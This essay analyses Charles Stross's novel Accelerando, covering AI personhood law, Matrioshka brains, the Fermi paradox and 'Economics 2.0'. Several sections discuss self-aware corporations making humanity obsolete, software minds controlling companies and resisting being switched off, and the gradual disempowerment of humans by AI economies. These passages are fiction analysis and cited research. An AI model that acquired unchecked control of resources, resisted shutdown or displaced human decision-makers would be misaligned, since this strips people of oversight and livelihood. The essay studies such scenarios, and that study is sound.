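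A real court could get past this arrangement of companies. American judges can undo transfers that a debtor makes to cheat a creditor, and can treat a cluster of shell companies as a single business. If they could give orders to whoever runs the central software, they would not need to act within the fifty milliseconds that each company owns a song. Stross's scheme works best against opponents who have to sue one company at a time.

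In "Halo", Amber escapes her mother by becoming the property of a company, whereas Manfred uses companies to protect property from a claimant. Amber's company takes over her mother's authority but follows Amber's orders. The scheme works because she is already on her way to Jupiter. It would fail immediately in an American court, since the constitution forbids slavery and a child can generally back out of a contract.

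### Copyright or civil rights

When Manfred offers Bob Franklin the uploaded lobsters as a crew, Pamela mentions that the laboratory the lobsters escaped from is also uploading cats to guide bombs. Manfred asks her to imagine waking a thousand times inside a bomb, only to die each time. She sees no harm in it, since software can run again on another machine. Franklin proposes to buy the rights to the lobsters, as he would for any other program. Manfred refuses, calling them free citizens, and insists on an employment contract. He can insist because that morning he patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft and gave the patent to his foundation.

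Franklin doubts that ten million simulated neurons and a language program amount to a mind, and Manfred answers that people will one day say the same about Franklin. He argues that humans will be uploading themselves within a few years, so whether or not the lobsters are clever, the rule Franklin sets for them may soon apply to him.

By the time of "Tourist", Franklin has died of a brain tumour and survives as a partial upload, which his followers, the Franklin Collective, take turns running in their own brains. Gianni wants their support for the Equal Rights Amendment, the law he is campaigning for. Without it, he says, uploads would come under copyright law when they should have civil rights. Annette describes this as a world in which "to die is to become property".

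The Collective opposes the amendment because it equates one mind with one person. Its members ask whether a vote should go to each body, each individual or each group mind. Manfred also asks what happens to Franklin's rights when his followers stop running him, and when they start again. The amendment doesn't address this, and the question would be harder still for minds that can fork, since a candidate could copy himself into a majority. Gianni settles for a bargain. The Collective may accept a provisional version, and in return he offers Franklin's upload the right to direct his own company as if he were still alive.

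### From shell company to self-aware corporation

That bargain would give a software mind legal control of a corporation. In the same conversation, Manfred asks for a new concept of a person that could cope with "sentient corporations", and in "Nightfall" self-aware corporations make humanity obsolete. Stross does not narrate how one leads to the other, but the early stories supply most of the steps. Current law allows some of these steps and blocks others.

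| Step | In the novel | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| A company counts as a person | Manfred's companies own patents and face lawsuits | Allowed almost everywhere |
| Software makes a company's deals | Scripts run the whole network | Allowed. Under an act that 49 American states have adopted, programs can form a contract that no human has reviewed. |
| A company has no humans in charge | The companies direct and own each other | Mostly blocked. Delaware requires human directors, and Britain at least one. |
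| Software has rights of its own | Gianni campaigns for the amendment | Not allowed |
| Software owns, sues and multiplies | Self-aware corporations | Possible only through a company |

When Stross wrote "Troubadour", British law still allowed a company whose directors were all other companies. Parliament ended this with the Companies Act of 2006. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a possible way to put a program in control of a company in the United States. A founder could set up a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow the program's instructions, and then resign. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for ninety days, so Bayern also considered two companies that own each other, the smallest version of Manfred's arrangement. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept it.

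Courts and legislatures have so far refused rights to software itself. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American copyright requires a human author, in a case about a picture that computer scientist Stephen Thaler credited to his AI system. Utah had already barred its authorities from recognising an AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill of 2025 would go further and stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as a radical option for the future.

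Some researchers favour giving AI systems only part of legal personhood. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. A state could, for instance, make an AI agent answerable for its contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for a position close to Gianni's on safety grounds. In their view, an advanced AI that can own property and enforce contracts has something to lose by attacking humans, whereas one that is merely property does not.

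The novel gives some reason to doubt that rights are the decisive step. Manfred's companies can own property, sue and found more companies before any upload can vote. If software as capable as the minds in "Nightfall" took control of such a network, it would have those powers at once, without any amendment. Rights would matter later, when someone tried to switch it off. Requiring human directors is a weak defence, because a director who signs whatever the software proposes would satisfy the requirement.

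### The stolen glasses

A law that gives rights to minds also has to define where each mind begins and ends, and in "Tourist" that is unclear even for Manfred. The software agents in his glasses search, plan and negotiate for him, and report back while he sleeps. After a thief takes the glasses, his first words to the woman who stops to help are "Who am I?" He remembers his name but not his errand. He wanders into a hospital, then follows a group of strangers who turn out to be the people he came to meet.

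Manfred recovers part of himself by using borrowed spectacles to download the opinions and public material in his online backup. He can think more clearly, but his personal memories stay locked until he proves his identity, because the security meant to keep out impostors also keeps him out. The thief, Jack, still has the original pair until Annette buys it back for two hundred euros in cash.

Stross writes that in a very real sense the glasses are Manfred, whoever is wearing them. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a milder view in 1998. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him and trusts it as others trust their memory. Manfred's glasses pass that test easily, but Jack's behaviour counts against Stross's stronger claim. Wearing the glasses,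 Jack has Manfred's name, contacts and sales talk, and uses them to offer a church some lobsters to run a uranium plant. That night, himself again, he goes to the Collective and asks to be somebody else. Manfred is confused without the glasses, yet he still refuses to sign a hospital form that would take away his rights. The glasses held most of his knowledge, but he kept a good deal of his judgement without them.

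In May 2026, readers on a programmers' forum compared Manfred's agents with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose mascot is a lobster. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary chat apps, keeps its memory in files, and can deal with email and websites while the user is asleep. One sceptic replied that nothing from the book was coming true except the lobsters' broken English, which resembled the output of early language models.

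The sceptic goes too far, because Manfred's agents also run errands in his name and remember things for him, and a thief who copied an OpenClaw user's files and passwords could impersonate that user much as Jack does Manfred. The likeness is weaker for the mind itself. Manfred's agents feed his senses directly and do part of his thinking, so losing them leaves him slow, frightened and unable to remember why he came to Edinburgh. Someone who loses a laptop with OpenClaw on it loses an assistant and a set of notes, but not their own memory. OpenClaw can fill in a company's forms, but it lacks the legal standing that Manfred won for the lobsters and cannot hold an employment contract.

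## The Matrioshka brain and why its builders stay at home

By the end of *Accelerando*, the posthumans have turned most of the inner solar system into hardware for minds made of software. They have taken the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers around a star that use nearly all its light. Stross uses the brain to explain why no aliens have visited Earth. Minds that live in one gain so much from being close together that they almost never leave.

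### Dyson's swarm and Bradbury's shells

The Matrioshka brain builds on the physicist Freeman Dyson's paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Dyson reasoned that a growing industrial civilisation would eventually want all the energy its star gives off. It could dismantle a planet the size of Jupiter and spread the material around the star as habitats and collectors. These would radiate the energy they absorbed as infrared, which astronomers could look for. Dyson explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not the solid shell people often picture when they hear "Dyson sphere".

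Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist, adapted the design in the late 1990s for a civilisation that mainly wants to think. Dyson's swarm is a place to live, so its builders would keep it at a comfortable temperature. His Matrioshka brain has no living space, and its layers range from very hot to very cold. Bradbury named it after Russian nesting dolls. In "Nightfall", Amber gives Sadeq much the same description.

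Sunlight heats the inner face of the innermost shell. Machines there generate power from the difference in temperature between that face and the cooler outer one, as a power station does with its boiler and cooling tower. The machines use this power to compute, which turns nearly all of it into heat. The shell therefore gives off as much energy as it takes in, but at a lower temperature. Each further shell absorbs the infrared radiation from the one inside it and repeats the process, until the outermost shell releases heat too cool to be worth collecting.

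Cool surfaces radiate weakly, so each shell has to be larger than the one inside it. Halving the temperature quadruples the radius needed. Amber says the inner shells run close to the melting point of iron and the outer ones are as cold as liquid nitrogen. Around our sun, a shell at iron's melting point could sit at about a twentieth of Earth's distance, while one as cold as liquid nitrogen would need to be 26 times as far out as Earth, between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune.

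### Taking the planets apart

The demolition starts with small bodies, whose gravity is weak. Early in "Router", work has begun in the asteroid belt and around Jupiter, and Greenpeace has sent squatters to occupy the asteroids Eros and Juno. Mercury is next, then Venus. Superconducting loops around Venus's equator make the planet spin faster, which would help material escape, and by "Nightfall" Venus is an expanding cloud of debris. Mars, the Moon and the remaining asteroids follow, and then Jupiter's moons.

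The table shows how long the sun's entire output would take to supply the energy needed to pull each body apart against its own gravity, treating each as a uniform ball.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Sunlight needed | In the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.06 | 1.3 hours | Gone by the middle of "Router" |
| Venus | 0.82 | 5 days | A debris cloud in "Nightfall" |
| Mars | 0.11 | 3.5 hours | Gone by "Elector" |
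| The Moon | 0.01 | 5 minutes | Planed smooth in "Elector" |
| Earth | 1 | 7 days | Gone by "Survivor" |
| Jupiter | 318 | 170 years | Unfinished in "Elector" |

The builders can't capture the sun's entire output at the start. The sunlight that falls on Mercury would take more than 300,000 years to supply enough energy to dismantle it, so they have to turn the first debris into solar collectors, use that power to dig out more material, and repeat. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that this loop could consume Mercury in 31 years. In the novel it takes less than seven years, since Mercury vanishes during Amber's outward voyage.

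Jupiter is much harder to dismantle. Dyson reckoned that taking it apart and rearranging the pieces would take as much energy as the sun gives off in 800 years. Stross realistically writes that the gas giants will take thousands of years.

This makes Earth valuable to the builders. In "Elector" they have used more than half of the planetary mass inside the asteroid belt. Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon together weigh almost exactly as much as Earth, so by then they have used nearly all the nearby rock except Earth. In "Curator" Earth survives "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". More than a decade later, a network of space elevators around the equator is carrying its surface away. Refugees have already had Brussels copied to Saturn, building by building.

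Earth's plants begin to die before the demolition reaches them, because the shells of the half-built brain absorb visible light and give off infrared. The infrared still carries heat to the planet, but plants cannot use it for photosynthesis.

Stross is less careful about the computers. In "Nightfall" a million billion fist-sized machines orbit the sun, too few to catch more than a tiny fraction of its light. Side by side they would cover less than half of Mercury's disc, and if each weighed a kilogram, together they would weigh less than the asteroid Eros.

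### What the sun can power

The last bulletin in "Router" puts the unfinished brain at 10⁴² MIPS, or 10⁴⁸ instructions a second. The sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts, which leaves 3.8×10⁻²² joules for each instruction.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. The novel's machines have only about a seventh of that energy available for a whole instruction.

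The energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, and at about 40 kelvin (−233°C) the energy available per instruction would be enough to erase one bit. Ordinary processors erase far more than that, and an instruction that overwrites a 64-bit number would need a machine at 0.6 kelvin, colder than empty space. Even at 40 kelvin, the outer shell would have to be about a hundred times as far from the sun as Earth is to shed the heat.

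Adding shells doesn't avoid the limit. Each shell reuses the energy, but the whole set can erase at most P/(k ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₀) bits a second, where P is the sun's power, T₀ is its surface temperature and T₁ is the outermost shell's temperature. The temperatures of the shells in between cancel out. With an outer shell as cold as liquid nitrogen, the maximum is about 5×10⁴⁷ bits a second, half the rate the novel's computation would require if each instruction erased one bit.

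Reversible computing could make Stross's figure possible. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results. It keeps them, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backwards to return its working memory to its original state. In principle such a machine can use as little energy per step as its designers like if it runs slowly enough, though it still has to erase some bits to correct errors. Stross mentions the technique in "Curator", where the computers in Sirhan's museum give off only the "scanty waste photons from reversible computation".

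Bradbury's own estimate was much lower, about 10⁴² operations a second. This allows 3.8×10⁻¹⁶ joules for each operation, more than a hundred thousand times the energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature. Stross's number has the same exponent but is in millions of instructions, so it is a million times larger. He may have taken Bradbury's figure and given it the wrong unit.

The novel's timeline partly supports this guess. A total of 10⁴² operations a second is 10³⁶ MIPS, nine doublings above the figure at the start of "Router". At the growth rate in "Halo", nine doublings take under six years and fit into the outward voyage, but the 29 doublings required by the printed figure do not. But Stross also says the shells could support a billion civilisations like the one before the disassembly, which requires the larger number.

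Stross gives a third figure in "Elector", where the finished brain will match the computing power of a planet of six billion people around every star in the Milky Way. At the 10¹⁸ MIPS he assigns to a human, this is roughly 10³⁹ MIPS, about a thousandth of what the unfinished brain had in "Router". This lower speed would also be much easier to power. Each instruction could use over a hundred times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, so efficient machines could reach it without reversible computing.

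### A brain without its builders

Amber's crew visit a completed brain when they go through the router. According to Pierre, Amber's lover and one of the 63 travellers, it is half a light-hour across and has four hundred times the mass of Earth, a little less than all our sun's planets combined. No component is bigger than a fist. The brain floats a third of a light year from a pair of stars and draws its power from lasers the size of Jupiter. The crew are in a zone that screens traffic from the network and uses about a thousandth of the brain's capacity.

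The Matrioshka brain disappoints Amber despite its size. She had hoped for exotic alien science, perhaps stars that compute with nuclear matter, but finds the technology her father used to talk about over drinks. The brain's inhabitants are short of bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) and matter. Many of its simulated worlds run on physics that cannot support a human mind. The builders have gone, and self-running corporations and parasites live in what they left behind.

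Nobody in the story knows what happened to the builders. Su Ang, another of the travellers, compares them to a species that adapts too closely to one environment and dies out. Pierre wonders whether they connected to the wider network, wanted everything it offered, and exhausted themselves on luxuries. Amber suspects the routers are bait, perhaps left by an ancient predator to catch newcomers. The routers orbit brown dwarfs, dim objects too small to shine like stars, where only a civilisation close to its singularity would look. Pierre agrees with her that all this is "idle speculation".

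### Why nobody has come calling

Sadeq spends part of the voyage on the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. If intelligent life is common, some of it should have reached Earth long ago, so its absence needs explaining. After seeing the dead brain, Amber offers an answer, which amounts to four steps:

1. Fast minds depend on exchanging large amounts of data with little delay.
2. Distance makes every exchange slower and reduces the amount of data that can get through.
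3. Those who leave fall behind those who stay, so hardly anyone leaves.
4. At home, the minds turn all the matter they can reach into computers and compete for it, until the competition produces something that destroys them.

The router is almost three light years from the sun, so a question and its answer take about six years. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one would experience this as six million years, roughly twenty times as long as our species has existed.

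The returning starship shows how little data can get through. Near Saturn, with no propulsion laser to carry its signals, it exchanges plain text at 1,200 bits a second. Its passengers' minds take up dozens of avabits. An avabit is about 6×10²³ bits, and sending one at that speed would take sixteen trillion years. Once the ship is close enough, it transmits all the minds in several minutes.

Amber's time away also leaves her in debt. Sirhan sues her for nearly twenty years of child support that her other self never paid. The court calculates compound interest over the roughly 28 years that have passed at home, so the debt has grown to several times the value of her ship.

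Delay is already a problem inside the brain, however. A message takes half an hour to cross the one in "Nightfall", which would be 57 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. In a brain with an outer shell as cold as liquid nitrogen, the crossing would take more than seven hours, or about eight hundred years to the same mind. Minds that fast would have to live in small clusters and would rarely hear from the rest of the brain. A cluster that moved to another star together would keep its fast connections and lose neighbours it hardly ever talked to. So although bandwidth explains why one mind would not travel alone, it does not explain why a whole community would stay.

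Bradbury himself expected such civilisations to travel. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that they would move towards the outskirts of the galaxy, where erasing each bit takes less energy because the surroundings are colder.

Astronomers have looked for heat from such structures. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched data on about five million stars and found seven with unexplained excess infrared light. Another team soon found that background galaxies probably explain three of them. Partial swarms at moderate temperatures therefore appear to be rare near us. The search was much less sensitive to very cold shells, and a brain that had lost its power would give off almost no heat.

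### One exception is enough

In *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, Arnold objects that a single expansionist civilisation would threaten all available matter, even around the brown dwarfs where the novel's humans settle. An explanation for why civilisations stay at home has to hold for every one of them. If a thousand have arisen in the galaxy and each has a one percent chance of spreading, the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. A civilisation that spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the speed of Amber's ship on its way home, could cross the galaxy in a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

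The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues worked out a detailed version in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Their "grabby" aliens expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The team calculated that, if grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in ten thousand quiet civilisations must become grabby for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever been active in our galaxy. Stross describes space in "Survivor" as "dusted with the corpses of Matrioshka brains", and that many quiet civilisations would require the fraction to be even smaller.

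The exception could also be a small group. In the discussion under the post, Arnold asks why there are no pioneers like the Puritans, who would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one. By Stross's figures, a full brain could hold about 10²¹ minds of human size. If one in a billion billion wanted to go, there would be a thousand pioneers. They would easily have enough energy for the trip. In less than a millionth of a second, the sun emits enough to launch a ship like Amber's, which stretched the resources of the new states around Jupiter.

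Stross allows for exceptions. Amber says only that a singularity stays close to home "in most cases", and she believes some civilisations have escaped, including an enormous collection in the halo of the Andromeda galaxy and perhaps the builders of the routers. In "Elector", Manfred attributes ripples in the universe's background radiation to the waste heat of computers millions of light years across. His companion Sameena replies that the evidence would not convince most people. If Manfred is right, expansion has happened on a vast scale, and neither he nor Amber explains why it has not reached us. Manfred says they now know that a singularity does not eat all the matter in its path, but he does not say how they know.

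The people whom the singularity leaves behind are another difficulty. They think at ordinary speed, so distance is much less of an obstacle to them. In "Survivor", human settlers transform a brown dwarf's planets within ten billion seconds, or about 320 years, and then spread between systems through wormholes. If other singularities left similar refugees, some should have had millions of years to reach the sun. Stross partly answers this by having a few other species of middling intelligence live "furtively in the darkness" between the bright stars, where we would be unlikely to notice them.

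Wormholes also weaken the case for staying at home. The router network shortens the distance between its nodes, so a mind near a router could be many light years from home and still get answers quickly. The crew find that bandwidth through the network is scarce, which would discourage fast minds from relying on it. But the settlers in "Survivor" learn to make their own wormholes, and Stross gives no reason why the far cleverer minds they fled could not do the same.

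### Selling a claim on a distant star

One commenter on Arnold's post remembered an economic argument for staying home, but found it unconvincing. The argument was that a fast mind would never pay for a probe, because its whole economy would change a billion times before the probe arrived. But even if nobody looked more than an hour ahead, a trader could buy a claim on a distant planetary system, expecting to sell it an hour later to someone with the same plan. The last buyer would own the planets. Human investors do something similar when they buy a thirty-year bond and sell it the next day.

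Whether such a claim is worth making depends on how much the same resources would grow at home. Amber's ship and sail weigh about a hundred kilograms, and our sun's planets weigh 2×10²⁷ kilograms by Stross's figure. A hundred kilograms of computers at home would have to double about 84 times during the voyage to match what a similar planetary system would provide. The solar system's computing power doubles 29 times during Amber's outward trip, the period of fastest growth in the book, so sending the probe would still yield more.

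The calculation assumes that every trader in the chain keeps the bargain. If the claim changed hands every hour for seven years, it would be sold about 61,000 times. If each sale had a one-in-a-thousand chance of default, the chance of completing them all without a default would be about 2 in 10²⁷, low enough to wipe out the profit. The economy beyond the router seems at least that unreliable. The alien that helps the crew escape is itself a bad investment, hiding from its creditors, and Aineko considers the posthumans' contracts inherently untrustworthy.

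Growth at home must also slow down once the builders have used all the matter and light within reach. In "Elector", Gianni tells Manfred that the Vile Offspring will eat the solar system and "then they'll slow down". After that, a hundred kilograms would add very little at home but could still win a whole planetary system if sent to another star. Unless competition had already destroyed them, the minds of a finished brain would therefore have a strong reason to send ships.

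## Economics 2.0 and why humans cannot take part in it

The minds that build the Matrioshka brain trade under a system called Economics 2.0. Stross describes its effects in the bulletins and conversations of "Curator" and "Elector" but never sets out its rules. He introduces it as a set of "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms" that have made capitalism obsolete and ruined Earth's last great trading empire. In a guide for new arrivals on Saturn, he adds that it is more efficient than Economics 1.0, the human system, and therefore richer. Saturn is wealthier than any society the newcomers remember, but a backwater compared with its neighbours. Its people can't catch up, because "true participation in Economics 2.0 is not possible without dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

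Economics 2.0 spreads because it wastes less than human markets do. Human markets rely on trial and error, and most new companies fail. A market can also get stuck in an arrangement that every small change makes worse, even though a very different one would be better. Economics 2.0 avoids both problems, and its members trade optimally. Each new member gives the others one more good trading partner, so the advantage of joining grows until the old economy collapses.

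Arnold's *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* reprints a bulletin from "Router" in which Stross writes that capitalism and communism are both as obsolete as the divine right of kings. The new system has features of each. Algorithms allocate resources, much as Manfred's network of companies did in "Troubadour", but the participants still own things, bid for them and go bankrupt.

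They also have money, which Sirhan defines as "quantized originality", or measured units of whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another. Aineko gives a more technical account. Ordinary money stands for goods, while an option is a step further removed and stands for the right to buy or sell something later. A contract in Economics 2.0 refers to what each party desires and how each would experience the result.

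### A mind made of bids and requests

Sirhan explains the surgery to Amber's crew at a party on Saturn. The first people to upload themselves expected to get rich. They filled all the computers they could afford with copies of themselves, and ran faster than people with bodies. But each copy had the same human skills as the last, so the price of those skills kept falling. Retraining didn't help, because the new work was too unlike anything a human mind can do. Sirhan compares it to trying to retrain as a seagull.

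Surgeons can add extensions that let a person take full advantage of Economics 2.0. According to Sirhan, these extensions break the person's "narrative chain of consciousness" and replace it with a log of bids and requests between separate software agents.

When a human sells her flat, a single self remembers why she bought it, imagines living somewhere else and worries about the price. After the surgery, three separate agents request cash, bid for computing time to value the flat, and offer it for sale. The log records every step and the price may be excellent, but the self who thought of the flat as home no longer exists.

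Sirhan, who has not had the surgery, says that the result is not "a conscious human being", which could mean that it lacks consciousness or only that it is no longer human. Amber describes the processes she saw beyond the router as "postconscious", but she calls the runaway corporations of the solar system fully sentient. One of the corporate ghosts beyond the router tells her that individuality is "an unnecessary barrier to information transfer".

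Some humans try a partial solution, a treatment that adapts the brain to Economics 2.0. Sirhan says the cheap versions commonly cause CJD, a fatal brain disease.

### A bankrupt queen, the bailiffs and the Slug

The Amber who stayed near Jupiter joined Economics 2.0 too late. Her state, the Ring Imperium, imported brainpower and paid for it with energy drawn from the orbit of a small moon. While its neighbours were switching, Sadeq was still trying to reconcile the new contracts with Islamic finance, and the state went bankrupt. Because the law ties debts to identity, Amber escaped her creditors by ceasing to be Amber. She cut away the parts of her personality that had caused her downfall and gave the rest to a group mind.

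The debts survived her because the law makes copies of a person liable for each other's debts, to stop people from dodging bankruptcy by dying for a while. Corporations bought Amber's debts and sent bailiffs, which are limited liability companies that settle their accounts every hour, after the traveller who came home from the router. The bailiffs suspect that Aineko, the cat, holds the keys to hidden bank accounts, and they threaten to destroy Sirhan's floating city unless its people hand Aineko over. They let the city keep Amber. Sirhan thinks they might eat human brains if they had the chance, but "obsolete food is stale food", so human brains may not appeal to them.

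The crew have a weapon, a passenger they call the Slug. It is a self-aware financial fraud from beyond the router, disguised as an extinct alien to hide from its creditors. The corporations there use conscious viewpoints as money, and Amber bought her freedom from them with a counterfeit human civilisation, a simulated Iranian city with alien parasites occupying its puppet inhabitants. The Slug supplied the laser power for the voyage home in return for a place on the ship.

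On Saturn, the Slug takes over Aineko's old cat body. Pamela carries it off in a museum's space capsule, lets the bailiffs think they have the right cat, and dies in the encounter. The Slug then spreads through the bailiffs' network as a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Amber estimates 64 doublings, plus six hours for signals to cross the solar system, and Aineko predicts a crash within twelve hours. By "Elector", Economics 2.0 has changed so much in response that it has nothing but its name in common with the earlier system.

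The optimal traders can therefore be swindled, and even their system becomes obsolete. But humans gain little from the crash, because the successors of Economics 2.0 are even harder for them to understand.

### The argument behind the story

The case against human participation doesn't depend on aliens or bailiffs. It has four premises:

1. Competition rewards whoever allocates resources fastest and best.
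2. The fastest allocators are not conscious selves.
3. A person can join them only by becoming one of them.
4. Nothing protects the property of people who stay out.

If all four are true, humans must give up either their minds or their livelihoods. Economists and philosophers have given reasons to doubt each of the four.

### Can slower workers still earn a living?

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that a producer who is worse at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 contracts or clean ten rooms, while a person can write one contract or clean one room. The machine gives up 100 contracts for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person cleans and the machine writes. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, provided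 that computing power was limited and had more valuable uses.

But buyers can build more machines. If another machine costs a dollar an hour to run and cleans ten rooms an hour, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents to clean one. Ricardo's principle means there will still be work for humans, but the pay may not cover their food. Matthew Barnett made this argument in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI.

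In 2025, Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, modelled a long-run economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

In "Elector", a gram of the new computing matter can run through all the possible experiences of one person's life in a few minutes. By Restrepo's rule, a lifetime of mental work would therefore earn less than the rent on that gram for those few minutes.

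Uploads would face the same pressure from their own copies. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom pointed out that uploads could double their numbers in days or less. A single upload whose copies doubled daily would outnumber ten billion people in 34 days. Bostrom thought any welfare scheme that guaranteed each copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that if anyone can copy a worker for the price of some hardware, wages will fall towards the cost of running that hardware.

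Hanson also expects subsistence incomes to return once growth ends, with or without uploads. An economy that doubled every fifteen years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so growth must slow long before then. But populations can keep rising until incomes are low again. In 2009 he called the present a "dream time", a brief period in which most people live far above subsistence.

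All of this supports the premise about competition, but it doesn't show that the winners would lack consciousness. Hanson's poor uploads are recognisably human, and he expects many of them to find their lives worth living.

### Would the winners be conscious?

Bostrom's paper appeared the year after "Curator", and one of its scenarios closely resembles Sirhan's account of the surgery. Engineers learn to split an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Uploads then start buying skills they used to have, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and over time they lose out to more efficient competitors.

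The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious. In his other scenario the machines are conscious, but they spend all their time on drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Love, jokes and sport have disappeared because they are unprofitable.

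In one scenario Bostrom considers, minds like ours might survive because a bundle of skills about the size of a human mind is the most efficient unit. A mathematics module, for instance, might work well only with a particular language module. He sees no strong reason to count on this, because human minds may be a good design only for brains that nobody can copy or take apart.

The second is that play and art might last as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can sustain. Bostrom replies that much display in nature is meant to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need to reproduce. They could also pay an auditor to inspect their minds directly, which would take fewer resources than writing poetry.

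Bostrom uses both scenarios to weaken the belief that evolution tends to produce things we value, not as predictions. His argument is convincing on that point, but it gives less support to the claim that the fastest allocators cannot be conscious. If consciousness brought no economic advantage, competition might fail to preserve it, but would eliminate it only if it were a disadvantage.

The novel has examples on both sides of this too. Aineko is far more intelligent than any human but still has a temper and a strong sense of its own dignity. The corporations that chase Amber are apparently conscious as well, but that doesn't make them less dangerous to her.

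### Trading through someone else

Humans may not need to take part in Economics 2.0 directly. Millions of people own shares through pension funds without understanding how the fund managers' software trades. A human on Saturn could likewise hire a cleverer mind to deal with it.

A reviewer on the blog Call to Reason goes further and asks in *A Book* why Economics 2.0 should be beyond human understanding at all. The reviewer calls the idea philosophically lazy and quotes a passage, attributed to Vinge, in which greater minds differ from ours only in speed and memory. On that view, an open-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything those minds did. The reviewer compares Economics 2.0 to the CDOs of the subprime mortgage crisis, packages of debt that looked impenetrable but anyone could understand with enough effort.

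The novel partly supports this, since Sirhan and Aineko both describe the system in words that a reader can follow. But trading in it requires more than a general understanding. Many investors who could have worked out what was in their CDOs didn't do so before they lost their money, even though they had months to try. The bailiffs settle their accounts every hour, which is equivalent to 114 years for a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A person who needed a week to understand a deal would finish long after it was over.

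Hiring an agent solves the problem of speed, but the client can't check the agent's work and has to trust it. The contracts make this worse because they refer to both parties' desires, which means the agent would need a detailed model of what its client wants. If the other party obtained that model, it would know the worst offer the client would accept and could take nearly all the gain from the deal.

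Saturn's people have a superhuman agent, Aineko, who runs their city better than the earlier human-designed software did. But Aineko distrusts the contracts of Economics 2.0. The city's guide for newcomers compares signing one to the legal but stupid act of giving your bank details to the son of a Nigerian finance minister.

The premise that people must become something else to take part is therefore too strong. They could in principle take part through an agent, if they found one they could trust. They could also hold assets and wait, but this would work only if others respected their ownership.

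### Property, law and taxes

Robin Hanson thinks humans might keep their property in a machine economy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy of uploads that doubles about once a month, in which ordinary humans live on their investments like pensioners. If returns kept pace with growth, $1,000 would become nearly $17 billion in two years. He has also argued that machines would need property law to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would weaken the institutions the machines rely on. Workers today don't seize retirees' savings, even though they could outvote and overpower them.

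In the novel, ownership protects people only up to a point. When Amber comes home penniless, an old trust fund pays for new bodies for everyone on her ship. She assumes her father, Manfred, set it up, and if so, it has managed her assets for decades without her. But by then Manfred's own money is gone. The Ring Imperium owned plenty of energy, but this didn't save it when the price of brainpower rose.

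Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of mind can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may survive with a shrinking share of a growing total. He doubts that people who survive this way could protect what they have forever.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the present economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are too expensive. The novel contains both. Saturn's settlers are rich by our standards but have no influence over their neighbours, while the half-built brain deprives Earth's plants of light.

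Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did the work, firms that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. The argument supports the premises about competition and property without assuming that the machines are unconscious or want power.

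Stross's scenario depends on the technology continuing to advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

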